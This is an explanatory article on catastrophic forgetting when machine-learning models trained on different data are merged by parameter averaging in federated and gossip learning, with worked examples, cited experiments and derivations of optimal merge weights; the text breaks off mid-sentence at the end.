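# Catastrophic forgetting when a model is merged with a poorly performing model from another data distribution

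## Merging models trained on different data

Model merging combines several machine-learning models into one by averaging their parameters. Developers of language models use it to pool the skills of separately trained models, and hospitals can use it to combine models trained on patient records that must stay on site. Merging takes little computation because it needs no new training, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call it a mainstream part of language-model development. But the merged model can perform worse than the originals, and when those were trained on different data, a model that worked well for its owner can lose much of its ability in the merge.

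A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photo, and returns an output, such as the label "dog". The output depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Training usually goes through the examples in small batches. For each batch, it computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, then moves every parameter slightly in that direction.

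Two models have the same architecture when their parameters fill the same slots. Merging such models means taking a weighted average, slot by slot:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_m\theta_m$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the list of model $i$'s parameters and $\alpha_i$ is its merge weight, the share between 0 and 1 that its parameters get in the average. The merge weights add up to 1. (Many papers call the parameters themselves "weights", which makes this easy to misread.)

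Suppose two couriers in different cities each have a model that predicts delivery time in minutes as $a$ times the distance in kilometres, plus $b$. The first courier's model has parameters $a = 3$ and $b = 10$, and the second's has $a = 5$ and $b = 2$. With merge weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the merged model has $a = 0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 5 = 3.5$ and $b = 0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$. For a 10-kilometre trip, the original models predict 40 and 52 minutes, and the merged model predicts $0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 52 = 43$. In models this simple, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the predictions. This is not true of neural networks, because their layers do more than compute simple sums. Even in this example, if each courier's model was right about its own city, the merged prediction is 3 minutes too long in the first city and 9 minutes too short in the second.

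### Where merging happens

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, since phones hold photos and typed text that their owners may not want to upload. A central server keeps one shared model. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the participants, known as clients, and sends them the current parameters. Each of these clients trains the model for a few passes over its own data and sends the new parameters back, and the server merges what it receives. The merging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

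$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{t+1}$$

In this formula, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, $n$ is the total, and $t$ is the round number. If three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, their merge weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

FedAvg weights each client's model only by how many examples the client has, regardless of what those examples look like. The reason for this rule is that if every client takes part and takes a single training step on all its data, the average is exactly the model that one step on the pooled data would have given. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between merges because phones have slow connections. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but with the extra steps, the exact equality no longer holds.

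In decentralized learning, clients send their models directly to other clients (peers) instead of to a server, and each client does its own merging. The best-known form is gossip learning, where clients choose peers at random. *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* (Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2011) proposed it for networks where each computer might hold a single record, such as one user's profile. In one version of the method, a computer takes the equal-weight average of the two models it received most recently, updates the result on its own record, and sends it to a random peer. *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* (Onoszko, Karlsson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same idea for deep networks. Each client waits for a set number of models to arrive, takes the plain average of those and its own, trains that average on its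 own data, and sends it on.

When a server merges the models, every client gets the same merged model. With gossip, each client has its own model, so a bad merge at first affects only the client that made it.

How much of its own model a client keeps is a choice, and Ozturk, Atli and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification*, write the choice into the formula:

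$$\theta_i^{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,u_i^t + \frac{\beta}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} u_j^t$$

Here $u_i^t$ is client $i$'s model after its latest local training, $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours whose models it receives, and $\beta$ is the total merge weight given to those models. The client keeps its own model unchanged at $\beta = 0$ and replaces it with the neighbours' average at $\beta = 1$. With two neighbours and $\beta = 2/3$, all three models count equally. Ozturk and colleagues spread the training share of 277,524 small images of breast tissue over six simulated sites and trained models to detect invasive cancer. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. In their main experiment, FedAvg reached 0.8801, and gossip in which every site receives every other site's model reached 0.8751. The gap is not much larger than the standard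 deviation of 0.0037 they found for FedAvg over three repetitions with different patient splits, so it is weak evidence that either method is better.

People also merge models that were not trained to be merged. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing general-purpose model on a narrower task, and many fine-tuned versions of the same few public models are available online. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that can speak Japanese to get a model that can code in Japanese. By Crisostomi's count, roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, were produced by merging. Unlike in federated and gossip learning, the merge usually happens once, with no further training to repair any damage. However, the models share a starting point, which Song and Zheng consider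 the most important reason that averaging language models works at all.

### How the data can differ

A client's data distribution is the probability law that its examples come from. It fixes how often each input $x$ turns up and how often each label $y$ goes with it, and the usual notation is $P(x, y)$. One can split this law in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The term $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the input, in other words the rule that links inputs to labels. A distribution shift is any difference between two clients' laws. Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues (2024), in *On the effects of similarity metrics in decentralized deep learning*, work with four kinds, according to which of the terms differs:

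- Covariate shift: the inputs $P(x)$ differ and the rule $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Two hospitals have different X-ray machines, so their images look different, but the same fracture gets the same diagnosis.
- Label shift: the labels $P(y)$ differ, while the inputs that go with a given label, $P(x \mid y)$, look the same. Phone owners in Australia photograph kangaroos and phone owners in Norway mostly do not, though a kangaroo looks like a kangaroo in either place.
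- Concept shift: the rule $P(y \mid x)$ differs and the inputs stay the same. Two people type the same three words on their phones and mean to follow them with different fourth words.
- Domain shift: the inputs and the rule both differ. One speech recognizer learns from adults in quiet rooms, another from children on a noisy playground.

Whether a single model could suit every client, even in principle, depends on the kind of shift between their data. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, point out that under covariate shift there is one common rule to learn, so one shared model may be the right goal. When the same input has different right answers for different clients, some customization may be unavoidable. Label shift is less clear-cut. A good model can recognize both kangaroos and reindeer, but the best guess for a blurry photo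 that could be either depends on the country where it was taken.

Clients may also hold different amounts of data, which directly affects FedAvg's merge weights. Kairouz and colleagues expect real collections of clients to show a mixture of all these differences. They also note that most experiments up to then had created only label shift, by splitting one standard dataset by label. Passing such a test is little evidence that a method can handle concept shift.

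### Forgetting, in the original sense

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance that a model had already acquired. The term comes from research on training, not merging. The review article *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that drew attention to the problem. They trained a small neural network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it knew them all, then on the 17 "twos" facts, such as 2+5. Within one to five rounds of training on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

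French traces the problem to a network storing all its knowledge in one shared set of parameters. Training on the twos moves those parameters to values that suit the twos. The loss no longer includes any ones, so nothing keeps the parameters near values that would suit both. Modern networks still have this problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn one thing after another without forgetting what they learned before.

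How bad the loss is depends partly on how it is measured. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who timed how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. The network often relearned very quickly, so the forgetting was shallow, though later researchers found cases where the forgetting was deeper. This matters in gossip learning because a client trains on its own data right after each merge. If a little training restores the lost ability, the client has lost much less than its score right after the merge would indicate.

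Merging also changes a working model's parameters, but it does so in one arithmetic step and without new examples. The change need not be harmful. Crisostomi describes developers who merge models to undo forgetting. When fine-tuning has weakened a general skill in a language model, such as following instructions, they average the fine-tuned model with the original and recover much of that skill.

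### Whose data the model should fit

Whether a merge has done damage depends on the client's goal. The client may want a model that does well on all clients' data, or one that does well on its own distribution, regardless of how it does on other data. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg for the first goal, so it aims to minimize the average of all clients' losses, weighted by each client's number of examples.

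A merge can raise accuracy on the clients' combined data while lowering it on one client's own data. Suppose client A has photos of animals and client B has equally many photos of vehicles. A's model labels 90% of the animals and 10% of the vehicles correctly. After a merge with B's model, it labels 70% of each correctly. Accuracy on all the photos rises from 50% to 70%, but accuracy on A's own photos falls by 20 percentage points. If A will never need to label a vehicle, the merge has only made the model worse for A.

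Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, found that training only for the shared model's accuracy gave poor results on individual clients' data, and that more varied clients could make this worse. Kairouz and colleagues question whether a single shared model is "even the right goal". In their extreme example, every client has only one label. A shared model may then be very hard to train, while each client could reach perfect accuracy alone with a model that always predicts its one label. They also give reasons to want a shared model, including that it can serve new clients who have no data yet and that people can check it by hand before release.

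A client that cares only about its own data usually still has a reason to merge, because it has too few examples. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour et al., 2020) describes the trade-off between a shared model, which generalizes well but performs poorly for clients with unusual data, and a purely local model, which is trained on the right data but not enough of it. Such a client needs help from peers whose data resemble its own, but it may not know which peers those are because clients can't see each other's data.

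This also means that a peer's model can perform poorly for one client without being a poor model in general. Client B's model may be excellent at vehicles and still perform poorly for client A, meaning that it has a high error on A's data. An undertrained animal model would also perform poorly for A, but because of too little training rather than different data.

Listo Zec and colleagues ran experiments with clients grouped into clusters, where clients in the same cluster share a data distribution. Each client had too little data to train a model for its cluster alone, so it merged its model with those of a few sampled peers in every round. When clients merged by the FedAvg rule, a client could suffer catastrophic forgetting after averaging its model with a poorly performing one from another cluster.

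## What counts as forgetting caused by a merge

A client's model can get worse at several points in decentralized learning, and the merge is only one of them. To isolate the merge, one can test the model just before the averaging step and again just after it, on the same examples. The drop between the two scores is aggregation forgetting. Let $u_i^t$ be client $i$'s model after its latest local training, $\theta_i^{t+1}$ its model after the merge, and $A_i$ the accuracy on test examples from client $i$'s own distribution. Then

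$$\text{aggregation forgetting}_i = A_i(u_i^t) - A_i(\theta_i^{t+1})$$

Client A's accuracy on animal photos fell from 90% to 70% in the merge with the vehicle model, so its aggregation forgetting is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A negative value would mean that the merge improved accuracy. Both tests use the same examples and no training happens between them, so only the averaging can explain the difference.

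The same merge was a gain of 0.2 on animals and vehicles together. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a large gain of this kind in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*. They trained 32 clients on photos with very different mixes of labels, and let each client exchange models with one random peer in about a fifth of the rounds. On the clients' combined data, the individual models did about as badly as models that had never communicated, but averaging all 32 once at the end gave a model that did far better. This result doesn't show whether some clients lost accuracy on their own data.

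### Losses during local training

The term "aggregation forgetting" comes from *Flashback* (Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues, 2024), which splits each round of federated learning into two steps. Local forgetting is what the shared model loses while a client trains it on the client's own data, and aggregation forgetting is what the clients' trained models lose when the server averages them. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses similar terms differently, attributing "local" forgetting to class imbalance at each client and "global" forgetting to class imbalance across clients.

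Local forgetting mostly shows up on other clients' data, since a client's training usually improves its model on its own. Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky (2023), in *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning*, measure it for each pair of clients. If client $i$ starts from the shared model $\theta^t$ and trains it into $u_i^t$, the local forgetting on client $k$'s data is

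$$F_{ki} = A_k(\theta^t) - A_k(u_i^t)$$

One experiment trained an image classifier with FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, divided very unevenly among 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round. In round 1,200, local training lowered the accuracy of each client's model on the other nine clients' data by an average of 30 to 70 percentage points. The model with the largest drop had improved from 80% to 94% on its own client's photos, but it scored 0% on the photos of seven other clients. The shared model had scored 98% on the photos of one of those seven before local training.

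Legate and colleagues trace this to the usual loss for classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the loss falls when the right class's score rises or the other scores fall. If a client has no photos of ships, every training step lowers the ship score, so the model soon stops predicting "ship". Their remedy is to weight each class's term in the part of the loss that lowers scores. The weight is the class's share of the client's data, so the term disappears for any class the client lacks.

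With this change, average local forgetting in round 1,200 fell to between −2 and 17 percentage points. The individual scores are rough because each client had only 50 test images and the two runs had different clients in that round, but the gap is too large to be explained by this. The effect on the final shared model was smaller, probably because averaging restores much of what each client's model has lost, since the other clients' models still have it. With the best step size for each method, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.0% to 58.1% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. It did not rise on a set of handwritten characters.

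This local forgetting doesn't hurt a client that only needs to label its own photos, but it may hurt the client's peers, because the model it sends them is now nearly useless on their data.

### Drift and slow learning

Client drift is the movement of clients' parameters away from each other during local training. It often accompanies forgetting, which is a loss of accuracy, but drift itself is only a distance between parameters. Models whose parameters are far apart can still have an accurate average. The 32 models that Zhu and colleagues merged had not converged to the same parameters, yet their average was much better on the combined data than a typical one of them. Clients also drift when their distributions are identical, because each trains on different examples.

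Low final accuracy can result from slow learning as well as from forgetting. *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 69% to 55% and training slowed as the clients' label mixes became more uneven. The lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned some classes and then lost them or never learned them.

In one experiment by Pranav and Moura (2023), in *Peer-to-Peer Deep Learning for Beyond-5G IoT*, the merges clearly slowed learning. They trained 100 devices to read handwritten digits, with identically distributed data on every device. When all the devices started from the same parameters, it took 96 rounds for every device to reach 97% accuracy. When each started from its own random parameters, it took 155. Pranav and Moura blame early rounds in which devices averaged their models with very different ones. The devices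 still got to 97%, so the delay is not evidence of a lasting loss. (Averaging separately started models can also make accuracy collapse at the first merge, even with identical data distributions.)

### Measuring the loss over a whole round

Separating forgetting from slow learning requires following accuracy through training, which Aljahdali and colleagues did class by class. They divided most of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, again very unevenly, and sampled ten clients per round, each of which made five passes over its own data. For one round, they plotted the accuracy on each class of photo for the shared model before local training, each client's model after local training, and the new shared model after averaging. Many client models got worse at classes that the old shared model recognized, which is local forgetting. Averaging then lowered accuracy on some classes that a client's model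 recognized, which is aggregation forgetting.

In the second comparison, whether the merge did harm depends on the client. Suppose one client's model labels 80% of ships correctly, the other nine clients' models label none correctly, and the averaged model labels 10% correctly. The grid shows that the first client has lost 70 percentage points on ships and each of the others has gained 10.

For the whole round, Aljahdali and colleagues compare the shared model with its predecessor and count only the classes that got worse:

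$$F_t = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\left(0,\; A_t^c - A_{t-1}^c\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $A_t^c$ is the shared model's accuracy on class $c$ after round $t$. The term $\min(0, \cdot)$ keeps a drop as it is and turns a rise into zero. Suppose a model has accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three classes, and after the round it has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7:

| Class | Before | After | Change | Counted |
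|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

Mean accuracy stays at 0.6, but round forgetting is 0.2. A client whose photos all belong to class 1 has lost 0.6 in accuracy, three times the round forgetting, and a client with only class 3 has gained 0.6.

Because this measure counts drops and ignores rises, random fluctuation also produces a positive score. If chance moves one of two classes up by 0.02 and the other down by 0.02, round forgetting is 0.01 even though the model has lost nothing. The measure also covers both steps of the round, so it can't show how much of the loss came from averaging.

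The remedy that Aljahdali and colleagues tested, also named Flashback, provides the better evidence that averaging itself matters. It uses distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. While training on its own data, each client also trains its model to reproduce the shared model's outputs. After averaging, the server trains the new shared model to reproduce the outputs of the clients' models and of the previous shared model, using 1,125 public labelled images in the CIFAR-10 runs. Each model's influence on a class depends on how many examples of that class it has trained on.

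Aljahdali and colleagues set a target of 48.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FedAvg took 12 rounds to get halfway there and 82 to get three quarters of the way, and it never reached 95% of the target. Flashback reached the same three levels in 2, 4 and 10 rounds. The researchers also ran Flashback with distillation only at the clients and only at the server, and neither version matched the full method. The client-only version prevented the jump in loss during local training, so its remaining shortfall probably has to do with the averaging step.

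Flashback's server has public data and FedAvg's does not, which could explain Flashback's gain. Aljahdali and colleagues tested this by also letting FedAvg train on the public images after every merge, and its accuracy eventually collapsed. Access to the images therefore does not explain the gain by itself. The comparison still mainly shows that Flashback learns faster, and we can only infer that it does so because it forgets less.

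### When clients' data change over time

All these experiments give each client a fixed set of data. If the data change during training, a model can also lose an ability because no client has recent examples of it. In *FlashbackCL*, Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026) call this temporal forgetting and criticize the round-forgetting score for combining it with the effects of differences between clients. They divide training into phases with different data and measure how much the shared model's accuracy on each phase's test data drops between the end of that phase and the end of a later one.

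They split CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs and trained 50 clients for 200 rounds, with a new pair every 40 rounds. Flashback has a particular weakness here, because its running counts of examples per class never go down. A class that has vanished from every client's data keeps its influence on the distillation. FlashbackCL lets old counts fade, has each client keep a small, class-balanced store of past examples to train on again, and adjusts which public images the server uses. The results for an abrupt change between phases, averaged over three runs, were:

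| Method | Final accuracy | Temporal forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 15.7% | 0.179 |
| Flashback | 51.9% | 0.126 |
| FlashbackCL | 56.6% | 0.073 |

Ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, showed that the store of past examples accounted for most of the method's benefit. This suggests that the local data are the main cause of the loss, and merging differently would not bring back examples that no client has. Like round forgetting, the temporal score compares shared models, so it doesn't separate the effects of local training and averaging. Testing the model before and after a single merge does separate them, even when the data are changing, as long as both tests use the same examples.

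Two further results in *FlashbackCL* weaken the case that Flashback works by preventing forgetting. When Ojewale and colleagues turned off the server's training on public data, Flashback scored 15.9% under abrupt change, about the same as FedAvg. On CIFAR-100 with data that did not change, FedAvg reached 30.8%, ahead of FlashbackCL at 26.5% and Flashback at 23.0%. Ojewale and colleagues attribute this to distillation adding noise when there is no forgetting to combat, but the clients' data in that test were very uneven, the condition under which Aljahdali and colleagues found forgetting.

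### What makes a peer "poorly performing"

A poorly performing peer can be undertrained, trained on another distribution, or both, and the damage need not be worse when the distribution differs. Take the courier whose model predicts delivery times with $a = 3$ and $b = 10$, which gives the correct 40 minutes for a 10-kilometre trip, and merge it with one other model at equal merge weights:

| Peer's model | Peer's prediction | Merged prediction | Error |
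|---|---|---|---|
| Same city, undertrained ($a=1$, $b=4$) | 14 min | 27 min | 13 min |
| Other city, well trained ($a=5$, $b=2$) | 52 min | 46 min | 6 min |
| Other city, undertrained ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 11 min | 25.5 min | 14.5 min |

The client lost accuracy in all three merges, so all three fit the definition of aggregation forgetting. They may not resemble forgetting in the original sense, though, because in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment new knowledge displaced old knowledge.

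An undertrained peer from the same distribution adds no competing knowledge. Merging with it moves the client's model back towards an earlier stage of training, which seems better described as a "setback" than as "forgetting". The problem should shrink as the peer trains further, because both models are learning the same thing.

Merging with a well-trained peer from another distribution comes closest to the original sense of forgetting, because the peer's parameters encode something that conflicts with the client's data or isn't needed to fit them. More training for the peer does not help and could make its model less suitable for the client. Legate and colleagues found a clear example in a model that scored 94% on its own client's photos and 0% on those of seven other clients.

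A peer's model may score poorly on a client's data because it is undertrained, because it was trained on a different distribution, or both, and that score alone can't separate the causes. Both often apply early in training, when nearly every model is undertrained. Listo Zec and colleagues describe a client averaging its model with a poorly performing one from another cluster, but that model could be either well trained or undertrained. Testing the peer's model on the peer's own data would help. A high score there means that the difference in data caused the poor performance. A low score means that the model is undertrained or its task is hard, and the data may differ too.

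### Losses that later training repairs

Pranav and Moura (2023), in *Peer-to-Peer Learning+Consensus with Non-IID Data*, tested devices after local training and again after averaging. With 100 devices and identically distributed data, accuracy fell during local training and rose at each merge, so the merges were repairing the damage from local training. The swings shrank from about 8% at the start to 0.5% near the end, and every device eventually reached 97% accuracy.

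They then took two devices and gave each 50 images per digit, with 0 and 1 on one device and 7 and 8 on the other. Local training sharply lowered each device's accuracy on the digits it had never seen, to as little as 0% early on, and averaging the models brought it back up. On a device's own digits, averaging lowered accuracy and local training raised it, though these swings were smaller. So every merge caused aggregation forgetting on the device's own data, and the next round of training repaired at least part of it. The swings shrank over time, and were larger when the devices took more training steps between merges and when the task had ten digits instead of four.

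Measures of forgetting treat such repaired losses differently. Suppose the accuracy on some class goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 over five rounds. Round forgetting is 0.4 in both the second and fourth rounds. *HERO* (2026), a set of benchmarks for federated learning on changing tasks, instead subtracts the final accuracy from the best accuracy reached, which gives zero. *FedKPer* (2026) divides training into intervals, each running from a record accuracy to the first round that matches or beats that accuracy.

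The right measure depends on when the client uses its model. If it uses the merged model immediately, even a temporary drop in accuracy matters. If it always trains first, the fair comparison is between its accuracy after local training in one round and after local training in the next. Suppose client A scores 90% before a merge, 70% after it and 88% after the next round of local training. Its aggregation forgetting is 20 percentage points, but after local training its accuracy is only 2 points lower than before the merge. If it would have reached 91% by training without the merge, the merge has lowered its accuracy by 3 points.

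Accuracy swings can shrink without the model fully recovering from merges. In the two-device experiment, local training at first raised accuracy on a device's own digits to the level of a device that trained alone. Later, that accuracy settled towards the lower level of devices that averaged after every training step. Some of the loss on the device's own digits therefore lasted, but in exchange it learned to read two digits that it had no images of.

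## The cost of averaging two models that have different best answers

For a model with only one parameter, $\hat{y} = \theta x$, one can calculate exactly how much error a merge adds. Suppose a client's labels follow $y = x$, a peer's labels follow $y = -x$, and both have inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10. The best slope $\theta$ is then 1 for the client and −1 for the peer. Listo Zec and colleagues used inputs from the same range, but with ten parameters, to create an artificial case of concept shift.

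The loss is the mean squared error. On data with true slope $\theta^*$, a model with slope $\theta$ is off by $(\theta - \theta^*)x$ at input $x$. The mean of $x^2$ over this range is $10^2/3 = 33.3$, so

$$L(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^2 \times 33.3$$

The client's own model has a loss of 0 on the client's data, and the peer's model has a loss of $(-1-1)^2 \times 33.3 = 133.3$ there. If the client gives the peer a merge weight of $\alpha$, the slope moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the client's value $\theta_i$ to the peer's value $\theta_j$. The error that the merge adds is therefore

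$$\alpha^2\,(\theta_j-\theta_i)^2 \times 33.3$$

| Peer's merge weight | Merged slope | Loss on client's data | Loss on peer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 133.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 133.3 | 0 |

The added loss scales with the square of the merge weight, so a peer with a tenth of the weight adds only a hundredth of its own loss. Equal averaging gives a slope of 0, so the model ignores its input and always predicts 0. This is still the best single slope for the two clients' combined data, with a loss of 33.3 compared with 66.7 for either original model. FedAvg would produce it if the clients had equally many examples. More training would not help, since each model already fits its own data perfectly.

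A small merge weight limits the damage from one merge, but the damage builds up if the client keeps merging. After ten merges at a weight of 0.1 with the same unchanged peer, and no training in between, the client's slope is −0.30 and its loss is 57. Local training between merges limits this buildup. If each round of training halves the distance between the client's slope and its best slope, the loss settles into a cycle, rising to 4.4 at each merge and falling to 1.1 after training.

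### Why the peer has to be worse for the merge to hurt

The merged loss in the table is always below the weighted mean of the two original losses. At equal merge weights, that mean is 66.7 and the merged loss is 33.3. This holds for any model whose output is a weighted sum of its parameters, because the merged model's error on each example is then the weighted mean of the two models' errors, $e_i$ and $e_j$. Squaring it gives

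$$\big((1-\alpha)e_i+\alpha e_j\big)^2 = (1-\alpha)e_i^2+\alpha e_j^2-\alpha(1-\alpha)(e_i-e_j)^2$$

The last term can only lower the result. Averaging over the client's data then gives

$$L(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \le (1-\alpha)L(\theta_i)+\alpha L(\theta_j)$$

This inequality is the definition of a convex loss, so it also holds for convex losses other than squared error, such as the usual loss for logistic regression. Its right-hand side can exceed the client's loss $L(\theta_i)$ only if $L(\theta_j)$ is larger. So with a convex loss, a merge can hurt the client only if the peer's model is worse than the client's on the client's data.

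Averaging with a worse peer can still lower the client's loss. Suppose the true slope is 1, the client's model has a slope of 1.5 and the peer's has a slope of 0. The client's loss is 8.3 and the peer's is 33.3, but the averaged model has a slope of 0.75 and a loss of 2.1 because the two errors partly cancel.

The guarantee covers the loss but not accuracy, even for a linear classifier. If two models each get two of three photos narrowly right and the other badly wrong, and they miss different photos, their average may get only one right. Neural networks lack even the guarantee about the loss, because their loss is not convex in the parameters and can rise along the line between two good models (a loss barrier).

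### The best merge weight when both models are noisy

In the slope example the client has nothing to gain from merging, because its model is already perfect. A real client's estimate is noisy, because the client has too few examples. Let $v_i$ be the variance of the client's estimate, meaning its expected squared distance from the client's true answer, and let $v_j$ be the variance of the peer's estimate around the peer's true answer. The gap between the two true answers is $\delta$. If the two estimates are independent and right on average, the merged estimate has an expected squared error of

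$$E(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2 v_i + \alpha^2\,(v_j+\delta^2)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\alpha)v_i = \alpha(v_j+\delta^2)$, so the best merge weight for the peer is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j+\delta^2}$$

and the error at that weight is $(1-\alpha^*)v_i$. (For the slope example, multiplying these errors by 33.3 turns them into losses.) With $v_i = v_j = 1$, the results are:

| Gap $\delta$ | Error without merging | Error with equal averaging | Best merge weight | Error at best weight |
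|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The best weight removes the harm at $\delta = 3$, but it leaves the client only 9% better off than without merging. A client with mostly dissimilar peers can avoid damage by using good merge weights, but it needs similar peers to improve much.

Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, proved these results for estimating the mean of any two distributions with finite means and variances. They also worked out the cost of choosing the wrong merge weight:

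$$E(\alpha) = v_i\left(1+\alpha\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha^*}-2\right)\right)$$

Merging helps when the merge weight is below $2\alpha^*$ and hurts when it is above. At $\delta = 3$ this limit is 0.18, far below the weight of 0.5 used in equal averaging.

The limit falls as the client collects data. In one of Grimberg and colleagues' examples, the peer's true mean is one standard deviation away from the client's. If both have 5 samples, a merge weight of 0.2 cuts the client's error by 12%. If both have 50 samples, the same merge weight makes the error about 2.7 times as large, and equal averaging makes it 13 times as large. So a merge weight that helps early in training can become harmful later, even if neither client's distribution changes.

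By this formula, the best merge weight is above zero whenever the client's estimate has any noise. Grimberg and colleagues point out that the "peer" can be a fixed number such as 0, which statisticians call shrinkage. A fixed number at a distance of 3 from the true answer gets a best merge weight of 0.1 and lowers the error to 0.90, slightly better than the real peer in the table. So a small improvement after merging with a dissimilar peer is not evidence that the client learned anything from the peer's data.

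The main practical difficulty is that the formula depends on $v_i$, $v_j$ and $\delta$, which the client does not know. Grimberg and colleagues leave open whether a client that has to estimate them can reach the same error.

### Poor peers and foreign peers

The peer's variance and the squared gap enter the formula only as the sum $v_j + \delta^2$. In a single merge, then, it makes no difference whether the peer has too little data or a different distribution. But more data for the peer shrinks only $v_j$. The following table compares two peers that start out equally bad, again with $v_i = 1$:

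| Peer | $v_j$ | $\delta$ | Best merge weight | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, little data | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Same peer, ten times the data | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other distribution, more data | 1 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Same peer, ten times the data | 0.1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The first and third peers should get the same low weight in that merge, but a client that permanently drops the first loses a peer that would have become useful.

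The formula assumes that the client's and the peer's errors are independent. This is reasonable when the errors come from separate random samples, but less so when both models started from the same point and trained for too few steps. Their errors then tend to lie in the same direction, so averaging cancels less of them than the formula predicts.

### Many peers

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, extended the calculation to any number of clients. They treat each client's true mean as a random draw with variance $\sigma^2$, and each sample as having noise with an average variance of $\mu_e$. A client with $n$ samples then has an expected squared error of $\mu_e/n$ on its own. If $M$ clients with $n$ samples each average their estimates equally, each client's expected error is

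$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn}+\sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

As more clients join, the noise term falls and the term for differences between clients rises. The two effects balance when each client has $n = \mu_e/\sigma^2$ samples, so an additional client lowers the error only when $n$ is below that threshold, and raises it when $n$ is above. With $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the threshold is 10 samples. Averaging lowers the error of three clients with 5 samples each from 2 to 1.33, but doubles the error of three clients with 25 samples each from 0.4 to 0.8.

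In this model, FedAvg can greatly increase a small client's error. Suppose three clients have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. A small client has an error of 0.333 alone. FedAvg gives the large client a merge weight of 0.77, and by Donahue and Kleinberg's formula the small client's error rises to 1.48, because the large client's estimate, though precise, is of a different value.

Donahue and Kleinberg also derived the best merge weights for each client separately. A client should weight its peers in proportion to

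$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\mu_e/n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of samples that peer $k$ has. In the example, a peer with 300 samples should get only 1.29 times the merge weight of a peer with 30, whereas FedAvg gives it ten times as much. The small client should keep a weight of 0.81 for its own estimate and give the large client 0.08. Its error then falls to 0.269, and the large client's error falls slightly, from 0.0333 to 0.0325.

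With weights chosen this way, every client does best when all the others take part, since it can give an unhelpful peer a weight of zero. However, these weights depend only on sample sizes. The clients know how much true means vary on average but not which peers have means close to their own, and a client with an unusual mean may have a much higher error than the expected error.

### Limits on what weighting can gain

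One of two simple choices, FedAvg or training alone, is always optimal up to constant factors, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved for smooth and strongly convex losses and clients with similar amounts of data. With $m$ clients and $N$ examples in total, the errors are at most of order

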